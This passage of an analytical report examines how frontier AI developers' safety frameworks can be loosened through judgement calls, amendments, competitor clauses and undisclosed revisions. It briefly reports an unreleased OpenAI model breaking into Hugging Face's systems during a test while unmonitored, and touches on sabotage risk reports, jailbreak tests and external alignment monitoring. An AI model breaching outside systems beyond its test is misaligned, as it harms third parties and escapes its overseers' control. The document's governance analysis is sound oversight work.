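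Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves even more room for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. The company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised to do so for future models when it launched the previous one. The doubtful judgement therefore mattered less in practice, though another company could have made the same judgement and published nothing.

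At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also reviews test results and uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive can accept or reject its recommendations.

This last power can work like an exemption. OpenAI requires a model with dangerous capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is deployed. Suppose the advisory group finds that a model's safeguards fall short, but the chief executive disagrees and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI can then deploy the model without changing the requirement, openly granting an exemption, or explaining why the model deserved one. The company can maintain that it met the requirement because the person with the final decision judged the safeguards sufficient.

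Changing the people who apply a rule may also change its effect. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework assigns formal decisions to the advisory group and the chief executive, so OpenAI could reorganise the staff who do the testing without amending it.

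### Wording that leaves nothing to amend

Some provisions are loose enough that a developer can change its conduct completely and still comply. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities only if it decides the deployment "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible", so it could stop commissioning these tests without changing the text. OpenAI also warns readers not to treat its long, illustrative list of safeguards as a definitive checklist.

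Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its current safeguards, and Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. Anthropic could therefore drop a safeguard, mention this in its next report, perhaps months later, and still keep the commitment. However, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, and it promises more firmly to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with biological and chemical weapons.

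Anthropic keeps other goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public targets rather than hard commitments. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The amendment clause applies to the policy, and the policy names nobody who must approve a change to the Roadmap. The Board would therefore have to approve moving a commitment from the policy to the Roadmap, but not weakening it afterward.

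An amendment can make later amendments unnecessary. The second version of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance Board approval to be practical. The same revision dropped some fixed numbers, including the amount of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and replaced detailed lists of safeguards with broader standards. Staff could then swap one test for another without asking the Board for an amendment. A count of amendments after October 2024 will therefore miss changes that would have required one before.

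Better tests are worth having even if they make the rules harder for outsiders to follow. But the standard now depends heavily on who applies it. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### How OpenAI filled a gap in its framework

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it wrote, as a placeholder, that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

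In the summer of 2026, during a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring. It also promised to "evolve" its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

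OpenAI released Astra before it had finished the revision. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework. By then it had restarted the large training run. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

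Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. If OpenAI only had to settle the safeguards and describe them in an announcement, it had met the condition for lifting the halt by the time it rated the model Critical. If the standard had to be in the framework, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had amended the framework. The remark about updating the framework before any model reached Critical favours the stricter interpretation, but OpenAI phrased it as an expectation and didn't state in the halt rule where the standard must appear. The lenient interpretation seems at least as faithful to the text.

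On that interpretation, OpenAI set the standard for the most dangerous model it had rated without using its amendment procedure. The new measures were still demanding. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitored (inference is the running of models), and it delayed parts of its research. So OpenAI did apply safeguards despite the gap in the framework. But a company can withdraw requirements by announcement if it introduced them that way, and the amendment clause gives neither the advisory group nor the Board a role in that decision unless the requirements become part of the framework.

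### What staff reports and outside reviews can catch

Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report suspected violations of the company's framework. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and offers a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a Board member. The company must investigate promptly, correct any violations it finds and update the Board every quarter. It must promptly notify the Board of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern, and the company commits to investigating appropriately.

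About once a year, Anthropic also has an outside party check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late or that the company never briefed the Trust. A reviewer working from documents might miss that a required safeguard was switched off, but an engineer who knows about it can report it.

Anthropic's review of its own first year shows what such checks turn up and what can happen next. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls:

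- it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline;
- it had replaced some placeholder tests without amending the policy, which on one interpretation it needed to do;
- some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities;
- one set of evaluations was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and the delay improved the late evaluations. Anthropic began tracking the gaps in response to the third shortfall and changed the policy in response to the others, for example by extending the three-month interval to six months. These changes may well have been sensible, but the company responded to most of the departures found in a compliance check by rewriting the rules.

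Staff reports and procedural reviews cannot catch a loosening of the policy that the company adopted properly, because both compare the company's conduct with the current text. Suppose Anthropic's policy required a particular safeguard, and the Board deleted the requirement on the day of a release. An employee who reported the missing safeguard would be describing something the policy now allowed. The outside reviewer would check that the right people had proposed the change, that the Board had approved it after consulting the Trust, and that the new text and the changelog had appeared on time. If so, Anthropic would pass, because it says this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

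Someone who assesses the danger directly is more likely to notice a missing safeguard. An external reviewer of a Risk Report can disagree with Anthropic about the overall level of risk even if the policy no longer requires that safeguard, and the Trust can ask for such a review. OpenAI began a comparable arrangement in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Employees can also object to an amendment on its merits, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These reviewers and employees can make it harder for a company to delete a rule, though they cannot restore one it has deleted.

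## Clauses that lower requirements when a competitor releases first

A developer can write a clause into its framework that permits weaker safeguards if a rival takes a specified action. If that happens, the developer may lower its safeguards without amending or violating the framework. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, as section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

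Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The adjustment applies to the same area of capability, so if a rival released a model that is good at hacking, this would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

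In its announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company summarised the clause as four conditions. Before adjusting its requirements it would:

- confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

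The announcement mentions only a rival's release, but the clause can also apply to a model that a rival has developed and kept in-house. The clause commits OpenAI to sharing information that supports its claim to be more protective, which the announcement omits.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. This gets the direction of the change right but overstates it, because the clause lets OpenAI lower the required safeguards, not drop them. OpenAI's changelog understates the change by describing the new section as a clarification of the company's focus on marginal risk and an approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards". Someone who read only the changelog might not realise that the requirements could fall.

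### Who judges whether the conditions hold

OpenAI doesn't assign anyone specifically to judge whether the four conditions are met, so the chief executive presumably has the final say, as with other decisions under the framework. Outsiders have no part in the decision, and they can check some conditions much more easily than others.

| Condition | What OpenAI has to judge | What an outsider can check |
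|---|---|---|
| A rival acted without comparable safeguards | Another company's model and protections | A released model, by testing it; an unreleased one, hardly at all |
| Overall risk does not meaningfully rise | How people who want to misuse AI would respond | OpenAI's reasoning, if it publishes any |
| Public acknowledgement | Nothing | Whether OpenAI made a statement |
| Safeguards more protective than the rival's | How two different sets of safeguards compare | Whatever information OpenAI shares |

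Confirming what a rival's model can do is hard, because developers struggle to establish this even about their own models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It needed more than three weeks of further work to conclude that Astra had, including outside benchmarks, a new internal benchmark and expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI had complete access to Astra, which it would not have to a rival's model. Developers can also be wrong about their own models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

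Safeguards are also hard to compare because they come in several kinds. One company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, while another screens its users more carefully or detects misuse faster. Even a single kind is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. A rival's score on different tests would be little help in judging which company's model was safer. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system, which could make the "more protective" condition easier to verify.

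The clause also has no rule for when a lowered requirement should go back up. If the rival withdrew its model or fixed its safeguards a month later, the reason for the adjustment would be gone, but OpenAI has not set an expiry date or required itself to review the change.

### Another way for rivals to affect the outcome

Section 4.2, like section 4.3, takes competitors into account. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's safeguards under that section, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

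None of the four conditions apply to this route. The group could conclude that somewhat weaker safeguards were sufficient for OpenAI's model because a poorly protected rival model was already available. OpenAI might then release the model without announcing an adjustment or showing that its safeguards were still more protective than the rival's, because the written requirement would not have changed.

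The framework doesn't mark where accounting for what is already on the market ends and lowering the standard begins. OpenAI could reply that nobody can assess risk sensibly without considering what is already available, and that section 4.3 covers any real lowering of the standard. But without a stated level to compare against, outsiders would struggle to notice a reduction, and a developer might honestly miss one itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post reviewing the new version, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

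### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so if it used the clause openly, there should be a record. The obvious place to look is the release of Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical and therefore the one with the most demanding requirements to avoid.

In its posts about Astra of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI makes no such acknowledgement and does not argue that a rival's conduct permitted weaker safeguards. It attributed its slower training to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. It also expected the safeguards to cause more friction for legitimate users at launch than it ultimately intended.

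These posts show no sign that OpenAI has invoked section 4.3. They are weaker evidence about the baseline review under section 4.2, since OpenAI never promised to announce how much weight it gave to other companies' models. An acknowledgement could also appear somewhere less prominent, such as a model's system card.

OpenAI can still invoke the clause. When OpenAI (2026) published its separate compliance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework but did not mention the clause.

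### From 90 per cent to 41 per cent

OpenAI's framework gives no percentages, but invented ones can show how much the clause could permit. Suppose a developer requires safeguards that stop 90 per cent of serious attempts to misuse its model, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40 per cent. The developer now has to be more protective than the rival, and safeguards that stop 41 per cent of attempts would meet that condition.

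Out of 1,000 attempts on the developer's model, 100 would succeed under the original rule and 590 under the lowered one, compared with 600 on the rival's model. The developer can truthfully claim to be more careful than its competitor while allowing nearly six times as many successful attempts as before. If another company then released a comparable model that stopped only 20 per cent of attempts, the developer would need to stop only 21 per cent.

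The "more protective" condition therefore does little by itself to prevent a large drop in requirements. Most of the protection has to come from the condition on overall risk, and what that condition permits depends on how the developer measures risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit on absolute risk covers all the harm a developer's model could do, while a limit on marginal risk covers only the harm the model would add to what other models and tools already make possible. The same model can therefore exceed an absolute limit and stay within a marginal one.

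Suppose the absolute limit allows at most 150 of every 1,000 misuse attempts on the developer's model to succeed. If its safeguards stop 41 per cent, 590 succeed and the model fails. A marginal limit might instead allow the release to add at most 10 successful attempts to the total across both companies. If everyone with bad intentions chooses whichever model is easier to misuse, all 1,000 attempts go to the rival's model, and 600 succeed, whether or not the developer releases its own. The release adds no successful attempts, so the model passes.

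The marginal result depends heavily on that assumption about the attackers. The table shows total successes under three assumptions, each with 1,000 attackers.

| What the attackers do | Developer releases nothing | Developer releases with 90% safeguards | Developer releases with 41% safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the easier model | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Half use each model | 600 | 350 | 595 |
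| All try both models | 600 | 640 | 836 |

The bottom row assumes that the two companies' safeguards fail independently, so an attacker fails only if both models stop the attempt. With 41 per cent safeguards the share of attackers who succeed is

$$1-(0.40\times 0.41)=0.836$$

A second poorly protected model then does considerable harm even when a less protected one is already available, because it gives attackers another chance. Its release adds 236 successes, which exceeds the marginal limit. With 90 per cent safeguards it adds 40, which is still over the limit.

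The result in the middle row also depends on the comparison. Releasing with 41 per cent safeguards seems to make the world slightly safer than not releasing, because the total falls from 600 to 595, but it adds 245 successes compared with releasing with the original safeguards. OpenAI's condition concerns the effect of making the adjustment, which suggests the second comparison. But if the stronger safeguards won't be ready for three months, a developer could argue that its real choice this week is between a weakly protected release and none, and the 41 per cent version would pass.

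All the numbers here also leave out people who would not have attempted anything until a cheaper or more convenient model appeared. A developer with very many users would have particular reason to count them.

Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, a costly safeguard may inconvenience legitimate users and stop nobody, yet an absolute limit would still require it. But marginal risk is much harder to assess than absolute risk, because it depends on other companies' safeguards and on the behaviour of people who try to hide what they are doing. The developer that wants to release the model is also the first to decide which assumptions are realistic.

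Marginal reasoning can also enter a framework earlier, when a developer decides which dangers to cover. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools. It credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria. If "existing tools" included each new model as it came out, every release would make the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI largely avoids this by using a fixed date. Its High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons similarly uses a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

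A rival's release can therefore affect only the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model is over the High threshold for biology. It cannot bring the model back under that threshold.

In 2025, Google DeepMind adopted a provision that lets marginal risk inform its deployment decisions. When marginal risk is one of several considerations, a developer may never need to declare that it has lowered a requirement. In that respect, such a provision is more like OpenAI's baseline review than section 4.3, which requires a public statement.

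### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic also ties some of its commitments to what its competitors do. OpenAI may relax a demanding requirement if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic, in version 3 of its policy, sets out a plan that it expects to carry out whatever others do and promises to do more in certain circumstances, listed in Appendix A. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past its threshold for automating AI research.

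| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
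| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments lowers a requirement. The appendix leaves out the important case, in which a competitor is close behind or ahead and cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic has not committed to delay anything in that case, and says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. The second situation requires strong safety measures from every competitor, so one careless competitor is enough to make it no longer apply.

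The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it may relax its safeguards, so the stricter requirement stays if it can't tell what a rival is doing. Anthropic's stricter commitments don't apply under the same uncertainty, because they require clear or strong evidence first. Such uncertainty may be common, since companies are secretive about unreleased models and a developer can seldom be sure that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic warns that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

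In other respects Anthropic promises more than OpenAI does. For instance, it promises to keep up its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons even if every competitor drops theirs. In its Risk Reports, it must also assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and admit when that risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. In the numerical example, Anthropic would have to report the 590 successful attempts as well as the small marginal effect.

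Anthropic has further duties if it determines that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and if it relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what benefits it sees in continuing. It must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause includes nothing like the veto that Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust hold when a marginal argument plays a major role.

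Appendix A itself only adds obligations, but a competitor's carelessness can still greatly change what Anthropic has to do. The report separately covers the dispute over Anthropic's earlier pause commitment, including whether the company gave up too much when it moved to this arrangement.

### Fixing the fallback in advance

Competitor clauses differ in how much they specify in advance. A fully conditional rule specifies both the event and the requirement that applies after it. The developer in the example might have written that, if a rival releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop less than 60 per cent of misuse attempts, its own requirement falls from 90 to 75 per cent for six months and then returns to 90. The developer could then apply the lower requirement without changing its promise. Engineers would know the lowest standard they might have to meet, and a government could decide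 in advance whether 75 per cent was acceptable.

At the other extreme, the developer reserves a power to amend, saying only that it may revise its requirements as circumstances change. Nobody can tell from this what would trigger a revision or what the new requirement would be.

OpenAI's clause lies in between. It specifies a triggering event and some conditions, but the fallback could be anywhere above the rival's level and below the original one. In the example, that means from 41 to 89 per cent, subject to the developer's own assessment of overall risk. A rival also has more influence over the fallback than OpenAI does, because weaker safeguards at the rival lower the minimum.

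The clause in section 4.3 is still stricter than OpenAI's amendment procedure. It lets OpenAI lower a requirement only if the company assesses the effect on overall risk, tells the public and stays more protective than the rival. The chief executive can lower the same requirement by amending the framework, without meeting any of these conditions. The conditions therefore constrain OpenAI only as long as it chooses to use the clause rather than rewrite the requirement or the clause itself.

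A company might well prefer the clause, because lowering safeguards under a provision it published long before looks less opportunistic than rewriting its rules the week before a release. A narrow exit can protect the rest of the framework, like Lohmann's part designed to break under stress, if people accept that the emergency is real.

Using the clause would also leave the framework's text unchanged, so anyone who tracks frameworks by comparing versions would miss it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next, a method that can detect a new competitor clause but not its use between versions. For outside observers, the public acknowledgement is therefore the most important of OpenAI's four conditions. Because this condition is required, OpenAI would violate its framework if it lowered its safeguards under section 4.3 and told nobody,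 however badly its rival had behaved.

### Whether one developer should hold back alone

The main argument for these clauses is that a careful developer may do more harm than good by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argues that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

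The argument for these clauses is strongest for dangers that depend on the least careful company. If a rival's publicly available model can help a novice make a biological weapon, another company's excellent safeguards won't remove the danger. The argument is weaker where each company's models create a danger of their own. If a developer's poorly controlled model breaks out of a test environment, the harm it causes doesn't depend on how careful competitors were. In such cases, the developer has little reason to change its safeguards because of what a rival does.

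Who counts as the responsible developer also matters. Most companies can probably find a competitor they consider less careful, and if each uses this to justify continuing, all of them can continue while blaming the danger on the others. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as one that accounts for risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. But several companies acting together may be able to avoid a risk that one company can't, and some of the others may be going ahead only because they expect that company to do the same.

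OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's partly guards against this spiral. Two companies cannot each justify lowered safeguards by pointing to the other, because they can't both be the more protective one. But several companies can all point to the same careless competitor and lower their safeguards to just above its level.

The developer also has commercial reasons to want the lower standard. OpenAI warned Astra's users that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A rival with fewer checks may therefore attract customers, and a developer could win some of them back by lowering its own standard to match. The release that triggers the clause thus also makes strong safeguards more expensive to keep, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to check the claim about overall risk.

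In the forum review of OpenAI's framework, the reviewer welcomes section 4.3 but doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than a rival, and doubts that the framework is strong enough to constrain the company. The reviewer still considers a public promise to stay more protective and share supporting information better than no promise, and thinks the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Without such a clause, a company might be tempted to insist that weak safeguards are sufficient, rather than concede that they fall short of its original standard and explain why it is releasing the model anyway.

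That benefit depends on the company choosing the candid route over the baseline review or a quiet amendment. A clause could also do more to improve the situation that triggers it. Anthropic hopes that its promise to match careful competitors will help avoid a race to the bottom, if those competitors invest in showing that they are careful. A company that does so gives Anthropic a reason to tighten its own safeguards. OpenAI's clause lets a competitor's bad conduct reduce OpenAI's obligations but adds none when a competitor behaves well.

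## What published revisions changed and what developers disclosed

The competitor clause was one of 42 substantive changes OpenAI made to its framework in April 2025. OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog with the new version, and a reader could have identified 18 of the 42 changes from the company's account. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the changes by comparing the two versions commitment by commitment, and did the same for eleven other revisions. Zhu's study is the first to systematically measure how much developers disclose when they change their frameworks.

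### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Zhu gathered the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit, 43 files in all. Only seven of these developers had issued more than one labelled version, which left 19 revisions to study. Zhu also collected each developer's own account of what it had changed. The accounts took four forms:

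- a redline (five revisions, all Anthropic's);
- an itemised changelog (six);
- a narrative, typically an announcement post (four);
- nothing at all (four, all by xAI, the company that makes the Grok models).

The main results come from 12 of the 19 revisions. Zhu left out the five with redlines, because a redline shows every change, and two others from early 2025. The sample also doesn't include the rewrite that Constantin reported OpenAI had promised in August 2026.

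Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu counts a plain description of current practice as the strongest kind, because it works as a standing promise in a policy document. The twelve revisions yielded 710 instances, with each commitment counted once for every revision it passed through.

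Zhu treated a change as material if it affected the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger, who must act, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu then classified each old commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and looked for new commitments. If a change both strengthened and weakened a commitment, Zhu classified it as weakened.

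Last, Zhu coded each change by what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change was announced if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without the direction or substance. It was silent if the account didn't mention even the class. In one partially announced change, Microsoft replaced a promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months with a promise to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would know that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled.

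For a revision with *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

$$\text{strict}=\frac{S+P}{M},\qquad \text{lenient}=\frac{S}{M}$$

The strict form treats a change as silent unless the reader could tell which way it went, while the lenient form gives the developer credit for pointing to the right area. In OpenAI's revision, 18 changes were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent, so

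$$\text{strict}=\frac{10+14}{42}\approx 0.57,\qquad \text{lenient}=\frac{10}{42}\approx 0.24$$

The "announced" category is fairly lenient. It includes the competitor clause because one of the twelve items covers it, even though OpenAI presented that change as a clarification.

### Before and after

| Developer and year | Earlier text | Later text | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its capability levels |
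| OpenAI, 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention |
| Meta, 2026 | "Do not release" a model that reaches the high-risk threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" | Stated the change |
| xAI, 2026 | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK | A judgement of whether each risk is acceptable, with no number | None published |

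Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, removing the "2x" figure and the fixed comparison period. The "2x" was only an example, so it never strictly bound the company, but an outsider could have used it to argue that a model had crossed the threshold. The earlier wording also covered a model that "can" accelerate AI development, whereas the later wording, read literally, applies only once somebody has used the model that way. Google DeepMind (2025) described the update as "strengthening our risk assessment processes" when it announced the new version.

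Stelling and colleagues examined the same revision, and one by xAI, because both companies updated their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. They found that Google DeepMind's framework had become less precise in several other ways. The old version said the safety case, the structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models, while the new one said safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without them. These changes lowered Google DeepMind's scores on several of the 65 criteria.

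xAI's February 2025 draft included a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version did not. The August version also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that the company "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds in August, after Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the cyberattack thresholds. Because the thresholds were in a draft, xAI did not violate a rule in force, and nothing in the public record shows why it dropped them.

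Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with slightly different text at the same web address or under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a new hyperlink. But Meta made a substantive change in March 2025, when it replaced the file available in February without changing the version number. Among other changes, it deleted two words from the statement of which models the framework covers, so that the statement no longer included models that only match the most capable ones.

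### How much went unannounced

In the eight revisions that came with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient reading. The strict reading also counts 134 partially announced changes as silent. In these, about a third of all material changes, the developer named the general area but left readers to find the change themselves.

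| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Share of altered old commitments that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
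| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | – | – | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 34 | – | – | 63% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 9 | – | – | 25% |
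| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | – | – | 71% |

(Naver is a South Korean internet company. Its 2024 version survives publicly only as an English summary page, so the count probably includes too many additions.)

xAI has no rate because there was no account to check its changes against. This makes the headline figure flattering to the industry, since it leaves out the one developer that explained nothing. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71 per cent and the lenient rate to about 43 per cent.

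The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. Zhu recalculated them for whole sections, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, and the strict rate fell to 49 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant to a reader who wants to know roughly which parts of a framework to reread, and the higher one to someone who relies on a particular promise, such as an outside tester who expects access to a model.

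Developers that wrote longer accounts did not reliably disclose more. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, mostly explaining why it had loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, yet 58 of the 86 changes were silent on the strict reading. In the announcement post, Anthropic promised to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and improve the rest. The account did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that the nearest equivalent of some security audit commitments was now in its separate compliance framework. Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest rate of silent changes of the eight on the strict reading.

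It also made little clear difference whether developers described their changes in a list or a narrative. On the strict reading, they left 70 per cent of changes undisclosed in narratives and 61 per cent in itemised changelogs, but three narratives and five changelogs are too few to rule out chance. Of all the possible ways to relabel the eight revisions, 13 per cent produce a gap at least that large. Developers that listed more items tended to leave a smaller share of changes undisclosed, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). However, the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover, so this is weak evidence that longer lists help.

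The evidence for redlines is more direct, though it comes from a single revision. Zhu traced Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but on the strict reading, Anthropic's two prose summaries did not mention two of them. The redline did not show whether those two changes made the policy stricter or looser, and it mixed the five with edits that affected no commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including two revised capability thresholds.

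A changelog is hard to trust if readers can't check it. Anthropic's compliance framework lists what changed in each of its four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Zhu's proposed remedy is a duty to list every material change and its direction.

### Which way the changes ran

Across the twelve revisions, developers materially altered 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 per cent). The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever developer one leaves out, so no single company accounts for the result.

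Weakenings were a minority in three revisions: Google DeepMind's of April 2026, Meta's of the same month, and xAI's of December 2025, which altered only four existing commitments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, concludes that the company's update improved the framework, particularly by raising a security standard, but calls the new governance section thin. Google DeepMind's revision had the lowest strict rate, and the review adds that it was the company's only version without a press release.

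The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision and 26 in Anthropic's version 3.0. With additions included, weakenings are just under half of all material changes. A framework can thus become longer and cover more subjects while most of the old commitments that change get weaker. Whether the new commitments make up for the weakened ones depends on what they require, since a promise to publish a report doesn't replace a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

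### Why weakenings might get less notice

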